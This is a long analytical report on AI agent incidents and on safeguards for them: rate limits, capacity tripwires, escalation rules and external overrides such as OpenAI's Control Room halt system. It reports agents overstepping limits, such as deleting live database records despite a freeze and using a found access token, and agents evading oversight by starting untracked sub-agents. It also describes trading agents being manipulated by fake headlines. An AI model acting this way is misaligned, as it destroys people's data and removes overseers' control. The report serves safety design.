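In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test experimentally whether the reported causes of incidents are right. They collected 253 reports and rebuilt 96 of the incidents on offline systems with invented data. Nearly every rebuild has a control version without the hazard reported as the cause.

In the Replit rebuild, the agent's instructions include a freeze, and a user reports a broken search function. Running the project's tests is a normal way to check a repair, but here the tests wipe a table of 1,206 executives. The table is in the live database in the incident version and in a temporary database in the control. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

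Across all the rebuilt situations, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2%. This supports looking first at permissions and surroundings, as Amazon and Railway did. The agents could still be partly at fault, because a weakness shared by all five models would not show up as a difference between them.

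In the version of the Kiro incident set in a cloud system, no model repeated the deletion. Wang and colleagues think this is because public reports give the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the researchers had to guess the context. The experiment therefore cannot settle the dispute about Kiro.

In 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them it had already read output that revealed it. The researchers then added a warning to every tool output, stating the hazard and its consequences. On the incidents that the models had repeated most often, this cut harm to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions, compared with at least 85% without the warning. Repeating the original rule in the user's message left harm at 67% to 80% of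 sessions. The hazard warning also requires somebody to know the hazard beforehand, which may not be possible in a new kind of emergency.

Newer models do somewhat better. On 63 of the rebuilds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. One of the original incidents was a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from an agent's cryptocurrency wallet. None of the five main models repeated it, but a much older and weaker one did.

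### Agents repairing live systems

Another way to test repair agents is to put a fault into a running system and see whether they can fix it. *SREGym* (2026) does this for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services working. Agents fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of the faults, depending on the agent and the model behind it. Adding unrelated disturbances made every pairing of agent and model worse at diagnosis. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because the evidence did not fit the disturbance the agent was wrongly pursuing.

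Stratus, an agent that undoes a failed repair before trying again, had the highest repair rate. Each attempt starts from the original fault instead of from damage done by the last attempt, which should make an amplifying loop less likely. But Stratus could not have undone the deletion at PocketOS, because such deletions took effect immediately at the time.

These success rates do not measure how often agents do harm, because a failed repair may leave the system no worse than before. *Incident-Arena* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm, as it counts any repair that reaches outside its permitted scope as a failure and rechecks the system under continuing traffic or after a restart. It also cites research by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents given vague instructions overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) keeps one system running continuously so that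 faults overlap, which is closer to conditions where one repair might cause the next problem.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts how such a loop could develop outside a benchmark. The essay responds to software engineer Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first to every fault and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but predicts that agents will one day face a problem they cannot handle and make it worse by trying to fix it. In this scenario, people join only after several failed repairs and have to work out both the original fault and the agents' changes, possibly while the agents are still making more. Hochstein does not cite a case in which this has happened.

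### Fifteen depositors in a simulated bank

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes simulations in which AI agents play the depositors and lenders who might run. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current agents.) One simulation has a bank and 15 depositors, all run by the same model. In each of 12 rounds, the depositors see the bank's finances from the previous round and choose whether to withdraw. They cannot communicate. The bank pays from cash first and then sells assets at a discount, so every withdrawal may weaken the position of those who stay. In a second simulation, eight lenders decide in turn whether to renew a loan to one borrower.

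Fu and colleagues simulated a bank with depositors and a borrower with lenders, and ran each simulation five times with each of seven models. Both the bank and the borrower would have survived if everyone had stayed, but the bank failed in 27 of 35 trials and the borrower in 29 of 35. No model was reliably safe. The bank survived all five trials with DeepSeek playing the depositors, but the borrower failed every time DeepSeek played the lenders.

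The researchers also tested three ways for agents to commit to staying. The software enforced these commitments, so an agent could not withdraw while its commitment was in force.

| Arrangement | Bank survived (of 35 runs) | Borrower survived (of 35 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 8 | 6 |
| The bank or borrower pays agents to commit | 19 | 18 |
| The bank or borrower asks for unpaid commitments | 25 | 22 |
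| Agents form their own coalition | 26 | 20 |

Payment was the least effective of the three because the promised money became another debt of the institution it was meant to save. Runs also succeeded more often when agents committed funds early. The success rate was 82% when more than 45% of the funds were committed within three rounds, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. This is a correlation, and agents may have committed sooner in runs that were already going well.

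Fu and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which uncoordinated agents were likely to fail, so the failure rates are not forecasts for real banks. Their main results also do not show whether people would have done better. The way agents reported their decisions may also have encouraged runs, because each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing and the software drew the action at random. A depositor that reported 5% in every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds. The same agent would probably have stayed throughout if it had been asked simply whether to withdraw.

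### One false headline, 400 sellers

In a study of trading agents, Wang and Saxena, who also worked on the incident rebuilds, first asked three models what to do with 300 shares in various market conditions. When an unsourced headline reported that regulators were investigating the company's accounts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6-luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without a headline, the models differed. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold, and GPT did nothing.

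The researchers then put agents with these habits into a simulated market for a share worth $100, where each agent made a decision every four minutes. The table shows the average maximum fall in the share price within an hour.

| Shock | No agents | 400 GPT agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
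| Sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Four hundred agents own 120,000 shares in total, the same number as in the ten-minute sale, but their sales after the headline lowered the price much more. The simulated bargain hunters buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, so the price settles about $2.50 lower. The headline reaches 14 agents in 15, and they all sell within four minutes, or about 470 shares a second, which should lower the price by about $5.80. The actual fall was larger, and much of the difference probably comes from buyers thinning out as prices become volatile, as they did in the flash crash of 2010. Two hundred agents caused a crash in more than nine runs out of ten when the simulation included this thinning, and in none when it was switched off.

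The headline triggers one wave of selling. The DeepSeek results in the other two rows also include an amplifying loop, because the agents sell when the price falls, which pushes it down further. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the largest fall grew from 17.3% to 35.9%, because the market had less time to absorb one set of sales before the next. The loop was even stronger when Wang and Saxena gave each agent a stop-loss order, a conventional safeguard that sells automatically after a 3% loss. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. A limit that made the agent stop trading after the same loss, without selling, caused no such collapse.

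This loss limit and a freeze on new orders after a sudden fall, both applied outside the model, kept the headline crash to 1.1% and removed the agents' effect on the other two shocks. The US trading pause for individual stocks did not trigger in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the five-minute average price it uses as a reference was falling too.

The agents pushed the price too low even when the bad news was true and selling could be sensible. When the share's real value dropped by 8%, a group of 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value.

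The agents in this market are simpler than real ones, and in most tests they looked up their decisions in a table of earlier answers. When GPT-5.6-luna made each decision live after the headline, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, the same as with the table. Changing the agents' timing made more difference. They had all acted on a four-minute cycle, which real agents do not. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%.

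### When many agents share a model

It is uncertain whether real trading agents would act together this much. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments which found that agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study which found that models copy analysts' ratings when shown them. None of the research it reviewed measures herding among agents in live markets.

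These findings may be compatible, because agents can act alike without copying each other. The agents in the headline experiment had no information about each other's actions, but they sold together because they had received the same text and ran on similar models.

Adding more agents does little to correct a shared error. Suppose that each agent's error has variance σ² and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of n agents is then

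σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In this formula, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.68, at which even a million forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones. Using several models helps only if their errors differ. In the simulated market, a mixture of the three models reduced the largest fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, because GPT agents did not sell on price alone. The mixture barely helped against the headline, which all three models reacted to in the same way.

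Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve employees writing in a personal capacity, generalise this point in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their model, when many agents share a foundation model, this creates a risk that remains however many agents there are. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their numbers are illustrative, and their claim about monitoring rests partly on the assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action. Railway's 48-hour delay shows that designers can sometimes make such an action reversible.

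Officials have begun to raise the same concern. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by trading agents.

### Where the stablecoin analogy holds

The comparison with Terra works best for the simulated traders. They received the same signal at almost the same time, sold before buyers could respond, and worsened the conditions that some of them were reacting to. Outsiders could also predict their behaviour, as with Terra's contract. Anyone who tests a popular model on a few headlines can learn roughly what its agents will sell. An attacker could bet against a share and then publish a headline likely to make the agents sell it, without having to hack them.

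Unlike the contract, an agent can stop when something looks wrong. In the Replit rebuild, two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, asked for permission and deleted nothing. When Wang and Saxena replayed two famous hoaxes, a hacked news agency's tweet and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, GPT-5.6-luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on a fake press release from 2000. An agent's ability to stop is therefore too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

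It is also hard to predict when an agent will stop. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions on the hacked tweet, often because it recognised the 2013 hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96%. Unlike with Terra, there was no rule that people could read to find this out. A published design is not a reliable substitute, either. The released code of the trading agent QuantAgent lacks the stop-loss and the risk-control component that its paper describes.

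The stablecoin analogy is weakest for the incidents that have happened. Terra's contract became destructive only past its reversal point, whereas the agents at PocketOS and AWS each caused damage with a single deletion that would have been just as harmful in normal conditions. There was no reversal point to detect, and a rate limit would not have helped.

There is little direct evidence of agents caught in amplifying loops. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified by cause, only two involved an agent whose attempt to recover from an error grew into the harm. When they recreated these two incidents, only one of the five models caused the harm, in one of its six sessions. The count of two may be too low, because they assigned each incident only one main cause and companies rarely publish details of failed repairs. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake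 and sometimes make things worse, but gives no figures. Many repair agents still need approval before their changes take effect, so they have had few chances to repeat a harmful repair unchecked.

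## Tripwires and escalation rules for an agent acting alone

Few such incidents have involved AI agents, so most of the evidence for safeguards comes from contracts, exchanges and cloud software that follow fixed rules. A small worked example helps show how far that evidence applies to an agent.

### A hundred servers and one repair agent

A hundred servers share 850 units of load, so each carries 8.5. Any server carrying more than 9.5 fails its health check. An agent restarts each failing server, which takes five minutes. During that time, the remaining servers share the whole load.

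| Servers out | Load on each remaining server | Health checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.50 | Pass |
| 5 | 8.95 | Pass |
| 10 | 9.44 | Pass |
| 11 | 9.55 | All fail |
| 15 | 10.00 | All fail |

The reversal point lies between 10 and 11 servers out. With 11 out, all 89 remaining servers fail their checks even though they are healthy, and each one the agent removes adds load to the rest.

Suppose a bad update makes 12 servers faulty at once. They fail their checks but keep carrying traffic until the agent removes them. If the agent removes one a minute, at most five are out at any time, and the last repaired server returns after 17 minutes.

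A designer might reason that a serious fault justifies a faster response, and add a tripwire that lets the agent remove three servers a minute once more than 5% are failing. The bad update triggers it immediately. After four minutes all 12 faulty servers are out, and the other 88 carry 9.66 units each and start to fail. From the fifth minute on, 15 servers are always out and the rest carry 10 units each. By the ninth minute the agent has repaired every faulty server, but all the servers in service still fail their checks, so it keeps restarting healthy ones. The tripwire has turned a 17-minute repair into a metastable failure. Terra's swap contract had a similar flaw, because it allowed more redemptions as the discount on UST widened.

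A tripwire that stops the agent based on the error rate would not help much either. No healthy server fails until the eleventh removal, so the error rate gives no warning as the agent approaches the limit. The tripwire would also fire at the start of this incident, when the faulty servers do need restarting.

Counting the servers that are out is safer. The agent may never have more than 10 out, and the tool that removes servers enforces this limit whatever the agent concludes. At five out, the agent calls the engineer, who again needs 15 minutes to respond. If no restarted server came back, an agent removing one a minute would reach the limit in another five minutes. After the call, the agent may therefore remove only one every three minutes, which gives the engineer the full 15. With the bad update, this slower pace lengthens the repair from 17 minutes to 31 unless the engineer approves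 a faster one.

If nobody has answered after 15 minutes, the agent stops removing servers. Restarted servers return to service if they work, and separate software refuses enough low-priority requests to keep every server at or below 9.5. The later the removals stop, the more the software has to refuse, from 0.5% of requests with 11 servers out to 22% with 30 out.

### Rate limits

The rate limit of one removal a minute works here because restarts finish in a known time. Under steady removals, the number of servers out equals the removal rate multiplied by the restart time. With two removals a minute and five-minute restarts, 10 servers are out, just short of the reversal point. If restarts slow to six minutes, perhaps because many servers are loading software from the same overloaded store, the same rate puts 12 out, which is past that point even though the agent has kept to its rate. A ceiling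 on how many servers may be out at once avoids this problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends both kinds of ceiling for groups of agents, one on how many sub-agents may run at once and one on how often they may call other software.

The evidence for rate limits comes from Knight Capital's losses without one and from simulated markets in which a loss limit and an order freeze nearly prevented the main crash.

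A rate limit has to suit the danger it guards against. Terra set its limit to deter price manipulation, not a run, and Maker's was too high to protect Dai in March 2023. No rate limit would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which was a single action. A tight limit also slows useful corrections, which is why researchers still disagree about the effect of Terra's limit.

### Measuring what is left

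The hard limit of 10 is right only while the load is 850. For a load of L, at least L/9.5 servers, rounded up, must stay in service.

| Total load | Servers that must stay in service | Servers that may be out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 85 | 15 |
| 850 | 90 | 10 |
| 900 | 95 | 5 |
| 950 | 100 | 0 |

A fixed limit of 10 would be needlessly strict on a quiet night and would allow a collapse on a busy evening. A tripwire based on spare capacity adjusts the limit as the load changes. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network-repair system with a similar safeguard. Before taking a device out of service, the system checks that the remaining devices can absorb the loss and that no work already under way would make the loss worse. The second check matters when several agents share spare capacity, because each could stay within its own limit while together they exceed the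 safe total. The system also blocks any action above a set size and passes it to a person.

Terra's contract had no such measure, and Amazon planned a limit on how much capacity its load balancers can remove only after its 2025 outage. These failures are good evidence that a controller needs to track how much is left, but weaker evidence that a tripwire on that quantity would have worked, because none of the stablecoins had one that stopped a run.

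Spare capacity is also much easier to measure for servers than for money. LUNA's market value did not fall to UST's until two days into the run, so a tripwire set at that point would have fired late. Holders who can see a tripwire may rush to act before it fires, as traders seem to have done with China's circuit breaker. In simulations, reserves made collapses much rarer, but only when sellers were not watching the reserves.

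### Stopping when the repair does not help

Restarting a server takes it out of service for five minutes, so a restart makes matters slightly worse before it helps. If the agent judged the result after one minute, it would abandon good repairs. But if it waits five minutes while still restarting one server a minute, it will have started five restarts before it sees the result of the first.

The agent could also restart one server and continue only if it comes back healthy. With the bad update, this adds four minutes to the 17-minute repair. If restarting doesn't fix the fault, the agent finds out after taking down one server instead of five.

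The network-repair system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* automatically reverses a change if a later check fails or the network's health drops past a threshold. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need to contact people, has the agent ask for help when it enters a loop or takes too many steps without a result. Experimental support for such rules is thin. The best evidence is the high repair rate of Stratus, an agent that undoes failed repairs, though its other features may have contributed.

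It is also hard to tell whether a repair has helped. Errors that keep rising after a restart might have risen faster without it. *SRE-Marathon* runs the same faults twice, once with the agent and once with no action, and reports the disruption in the first run as a percentage of the disruption in the second. Anything above 100% means the agent did more harm than good. Operators of a live system see only one of the two runs, and a temporary improvement can mislead them. A rule based only on UST's price would have classed the defence of its peg as a success during the brief recovery on 10 May 2022, the day before the defence failed.

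### Pauses and restart conditions

A short pause can end the metastable failure in the server example. Suppose the agent stops removing servers while 15 are out. After one minute, 12 are still out and every check fails, so a one-minute pause would not help. After two minutes, only nine are out, each server in service has a load of 9.34, and the checks pass. If restarts took 20 minutes instead of five, a two-minute pause would be too short. It is safer to end the pause when a stated condition holds, such as fewer than five servers out and all the others passing their checks.

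The mixed record of trading pauses suggests that no single pause length suits every emergency. Pauses can also create a backlog of actions that overloads the system when it restarts.

Some designs let a paused AI agent restart too soon. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines a pause that ends when a condition holds or an optional timer runs out. If the timer runs out first, the agent carries on even though the condition has not been met. The paper's separate "defer" command is safer because it triggers a new decision at the deadline, often to pause or to call a person.

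A company can also pause first and write the conditions for resuming afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after a security incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Over the following weeks, OpenAI defined stricter security requirements and decided which workloads could resume. Many were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delay. Writing the conditions beforehand might have shortened the wait, although nobody can foresee every kind of incident.

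### Tightening alone, loosening with approval

In the server example, once the agent has called the engineer, it can slow down on its own but needs approval to speed up again. It needs approval because speeding up by mistake can push the system past its reversal point, whereas a needless slowdown wastes some time.

OpenAI applied a similar principle to alarms during training. When monitoring detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system paged the safety, security and research teams. The company expected them to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. As OpenAI described the procedure in August, people still had to carry out the pause.

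Approval is a weak safeguard when the approver lacks key information. Terra's voters backed proposal 1164 to speed up redemptions when they could see UST's discount but not the harm that redemptions were doing. Anyone asked to loosen a limit should see how much capacity remains, alongside the symptom that prompted the request.

Some automatic loosening is reasonable, such as NYSE Arca's proposal to widen its reopening limits in small steps that it published beforehand.

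The main drawback of this rule is that every false alarm reduces the agent's freedom until a person restores it. If false alarms are common, the people handling them may start approving every request out of habit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a high volume of agent activity causes this kind of fatigue.

### An override outside the agent's reach

On Terra, redemptions diluted the votes that controlled the swap contract. An agent can weaken its overseers in other ways. It might start sub-agents that nobody is tracking, or use an access token it has found, as the agent at PocketOS did.

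Ordinary instructions are a poor way to override an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 81 incidents. In 45 of them, control failed through the same channel people used to instruct the agent, so their attempts to redirect it also failed. In the other 36, the agent worked without step-by-step input, so users had fewer chances to intervene before its actions took effect.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an override that does not depend on the model's cooperation. The system tracks all the company's research jobs that use its models. Each job needs the system's permission to get more output from a model, and the system refuses after a halt order. Jobs also get no more output if the system breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

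Under Tallam's approach to delegation, an agent can hold only powers that everyone above it in the chain also holds. If a manager may read and change records but the planning agent may only read them, no helper it creates can change them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that shutting down a coordinating agent should also shut down its sub-agents, and that a time limit should end any that keep running.

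A central override is an attractive target for attackers, and a fault in it can stop work that is going well. The override can also shut down more than it needs to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes cases in which people could deal with unwanted behaviour only by switching off the whole capability. They may hesitate to do that over a small problem.

### How fast a stop has to be

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. 凤凰网 attributes the delay to a cache of recent permissions, which the software uses to avoid requesting a new one every time, and reports that OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. Whether that delay is short enough depends on the process.

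| Process | Speed | What 35 seconds allows |
|---|---|---|
| Redemptions on Terra | A block about every seven seconds | About five more blocks in a run that lasted six days |
| The server agent in its emergency mode | Three removals a minute | One or two more removals |
| The deletion at PocketOS | Nine seconds in all | The whole deletion |
| Knight Capital's faulty router | About 1,500 executions a second | About 50,000 executions and $6 million in losses |

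A halt order also comes only after someone, or some program, has noticed the problem and decided to act. The tripwire must therefore lie at least this far before the reversal point:

margin = speed × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose the server agent removes one server a minute, software detects trouble instantly, and an engineer takes 15 minutes to decide. By then, 15 servers could be out if none had come back, but only 10 can safely be out. At that pace, a human decision is too slow to protect the hard limit, even if the final stop is instant rather than taking 35 seconds. If the agent removes one server every three minutes, it removes five while the engineer decides, so calling the engineer when five are already out leaves just enough room to stay within the limit of 10.

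In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity, and then allowed up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A stop that waited for both steps could take an hour, so making the halt itself a few seconds faster would hardly matter. 凤凰网 reported in November that the monitors could also pause a job directly when the risk was high enough. OpenAI said monitoring used about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

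Stopping a model's output does not cancel commands it has already sent. If the agent has queued 20 removals, a halt order leaves all 20 in the queue. A limit of ten removals, built into the tool that carries them out, takes effect almost immediately because the tool can reject the eleventh.

### What current proposals specify

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. The triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents and one group taking an abnormal share of resources. The mildest responses are higher transaction costs and rate limits for the fastest agents, and the strongest is a pause on all non-essential activity. After a halt, full operation resumes only once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Many trading pauses lacked such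 a restart condition. But the paper sets no numerical thresholds and does not test the breakers. Raising transaction costs also resembles Terra's fee, which reached 40% without ending the run.

Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the monitoring details from the agents so that they cannot game it. This might weaken a magnet effect, although agents could still learn roughly where a threshold is by watching when halts occur.

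Several proposals from 2026 specify when an agent should call a person. In *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), the agent checks its rules before every consequential action. It escalates if a rule forbids the action outright, the action is irreversible, or the agent is unsure whether the rules allow it. Extra rules can take effect during an incident. In the paper's example, during a disruption to suppliers, a person must review every change of supplier, even one that would normally need no approval.

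Bandara and colleagues tested this check on one supply-chain system, with ten differently worded runs of each of four scenarios. The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, and the check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. The researchers stress that the agent never called a person needlessly. Missed calls matter more for safety, though, and the agent missed one of the 20 calls it should have made. That result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. In both failed runs, the agent found the right rules but drew the wrong conclusion from them. The agent also receives the rules as text in its instructions, a channel that often failed in real incidents. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that some uses need a separate enforcement layer.

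Besides its limit on loops, *A2H* has similar triggers for low confidence in the next step and for irreversible actions. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, divide rules into hard and soft. Hard rules block an action, such as a destructive command or a large payment, or send it to a person. Soft rules only flag a risk, such as trading in volatile shares. Cheng, Cheng and Siu state that nobody has yet validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives. Tallam built and tested the decision-making core, which takes a few millionths of a second per decision, but not the full system with a working agent.

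*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns the decision to act alone into a formula. Let B be the action's blast radius, meaning how much of the system it could affect, and B_max the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration. Let r be a score for how easily that type of action can be undone. The agent's rollback confidence is then

RC = 1 − (B/B_max) × (1 − r)

The agent acts alone if RC reaches a set threshold and otherwise asks a person. Restoring an old configuration has an r of 0.90, and a restart has an r of 0.10. These values come from 30 hand-labelled recovery records. A restart with half the largest blast radius therefore has an RC of 0.55.

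The formula is weak because B_max depends on the alternatives. A restart affecting 50 servers when the worst alternative affects 100 gets the same score, 0.55, as a restart affecting one server when the worst alternative affects two. The formula should be used with an absolute limit, such as a minimum number of servers that must stay in service.

These proposals cover when to call a person in more detail than what happens if nobody answers. Bandara and colleagues give no deadline for the reply, and Tallam's "escalate" command also waits indefinitely. Waiting is a sensible default before an irreversible payment or deletion, but a poor one while a system is failing, because the agent's last settings stay in force and the fault may spread.

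### When waiting or stopping does the harm

Human approval can arrive too late to be useful. If the server agent had to ask before every restart, the 12 faulty servers would keep failing for at least 15 minutes before the first repair. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for controlling agents in companies, uses a similar restart as an example and describes the controlled version as only slightly slower, but it does not measure the delay.

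The objection rules out requiring approval for every step, but some steps can still require it. While fewer than five servers are out, the agent can act freely because its mistakes are small and wear off within minutes. The hard limit needs no human decision. Approval can then cover actions that cannot be undone, and for many of these, waiting does little harm. The agent at PocketOS was fixing a test system, so no emergency justified a deletion without approval.

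Engineers are also more likely to give each request proper attention if the agent asks less often. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) adjusts how readily an agent escalates based on the on-call engineers' workload, the importance of the service and the agent's confidence in its diagnosis. It also lets the agent gather more evidence or deliberately do nothing. Taking workload into account is sensible on an ordinary day, but engineers are busiest during the largest incidents, so the agent could escalate least when it most needs help.

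A good default can include an action other than stopping, because stopping is dangerous in some emergencies. In May 2010, for example, trading firms' automatic pauses removed buyers from the market. In the server example, suppose the 12 faulty servers were corrupting customers' orders instead of running slowly. The default of leaving failing servers in service would then spread the damage. It would be better to refuse 1.6% of requests, which lowers the load to 836 and allows up to 12 servers to be out of service, and then remove all 12.

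The choice depends on which mistake would cost more. Let H be the cost of stopping a repair that was helping, A the cost of continuing one that was doing harm, and p the probability that it is doing harm. Stopping is better if

p > H/(A + H)

If a needless stop costs $10,000 and a harmful repair costs $190,000, the agent should stop once the probability of harm exceeds 5%. If the costs are reversed, it should continue until that probability exceeds 95%. OpenAI can let its override block everything when in doubt because stopping a research job mostly loses time, but the same default would be wrong for software that keeps a hospital's power on.

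*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a kill switch needs triggers that someone can specify beforehand, and a rollback needs a known safe state to return to. Both may be missing when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. A tripwire on spare capacity partly solves this, because it fires whatever the reason the servers are out, so nobody has to foresee the fault. It does not help with harms nobody thought to measure or actions nobody can reverse.

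### How strong the evidence is

| Rule | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Knight Capital's losses without one; simulated trading agents; limits that were too loose or served another purpose at Terra and Maker | Moderate for repeated actions; no help against a single deletion |
| Tripwire on remaining backing or spare capacity | Terra's contract ignored LUNA's value; Amazon's load balancers removed healthy zones; the server arithmetic | Moderate that its absence is dangerous; weak that adding one prevents a collapse |
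| Stop when the action has not helped | Stratus's repair rate; automatic reversal in a network-repair design | Weak |
| Timed pause with a restart condition | Trading pauses in 2010, 2015 and 2016; Amazon's recovery in 2025 | Moderate that pauses can work and that a bad length or restart does harm; weak for conditions fixed beforehand |
| Automatic tightening, human approval for loosening | Proposal 1164; OpenAI's 30-minute rule, without published results | Weak |
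| Override that the controller cannot dilute | Terra's votes; 45 of 81 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Moderate that a shared channel fails; weak that a separate one is enough |
| Early call to a person, with a default if nobody answers | Cloud outages that ended when engineers turned work away; the server arithmetic | Moderate for refusing load; untested for AI agents |
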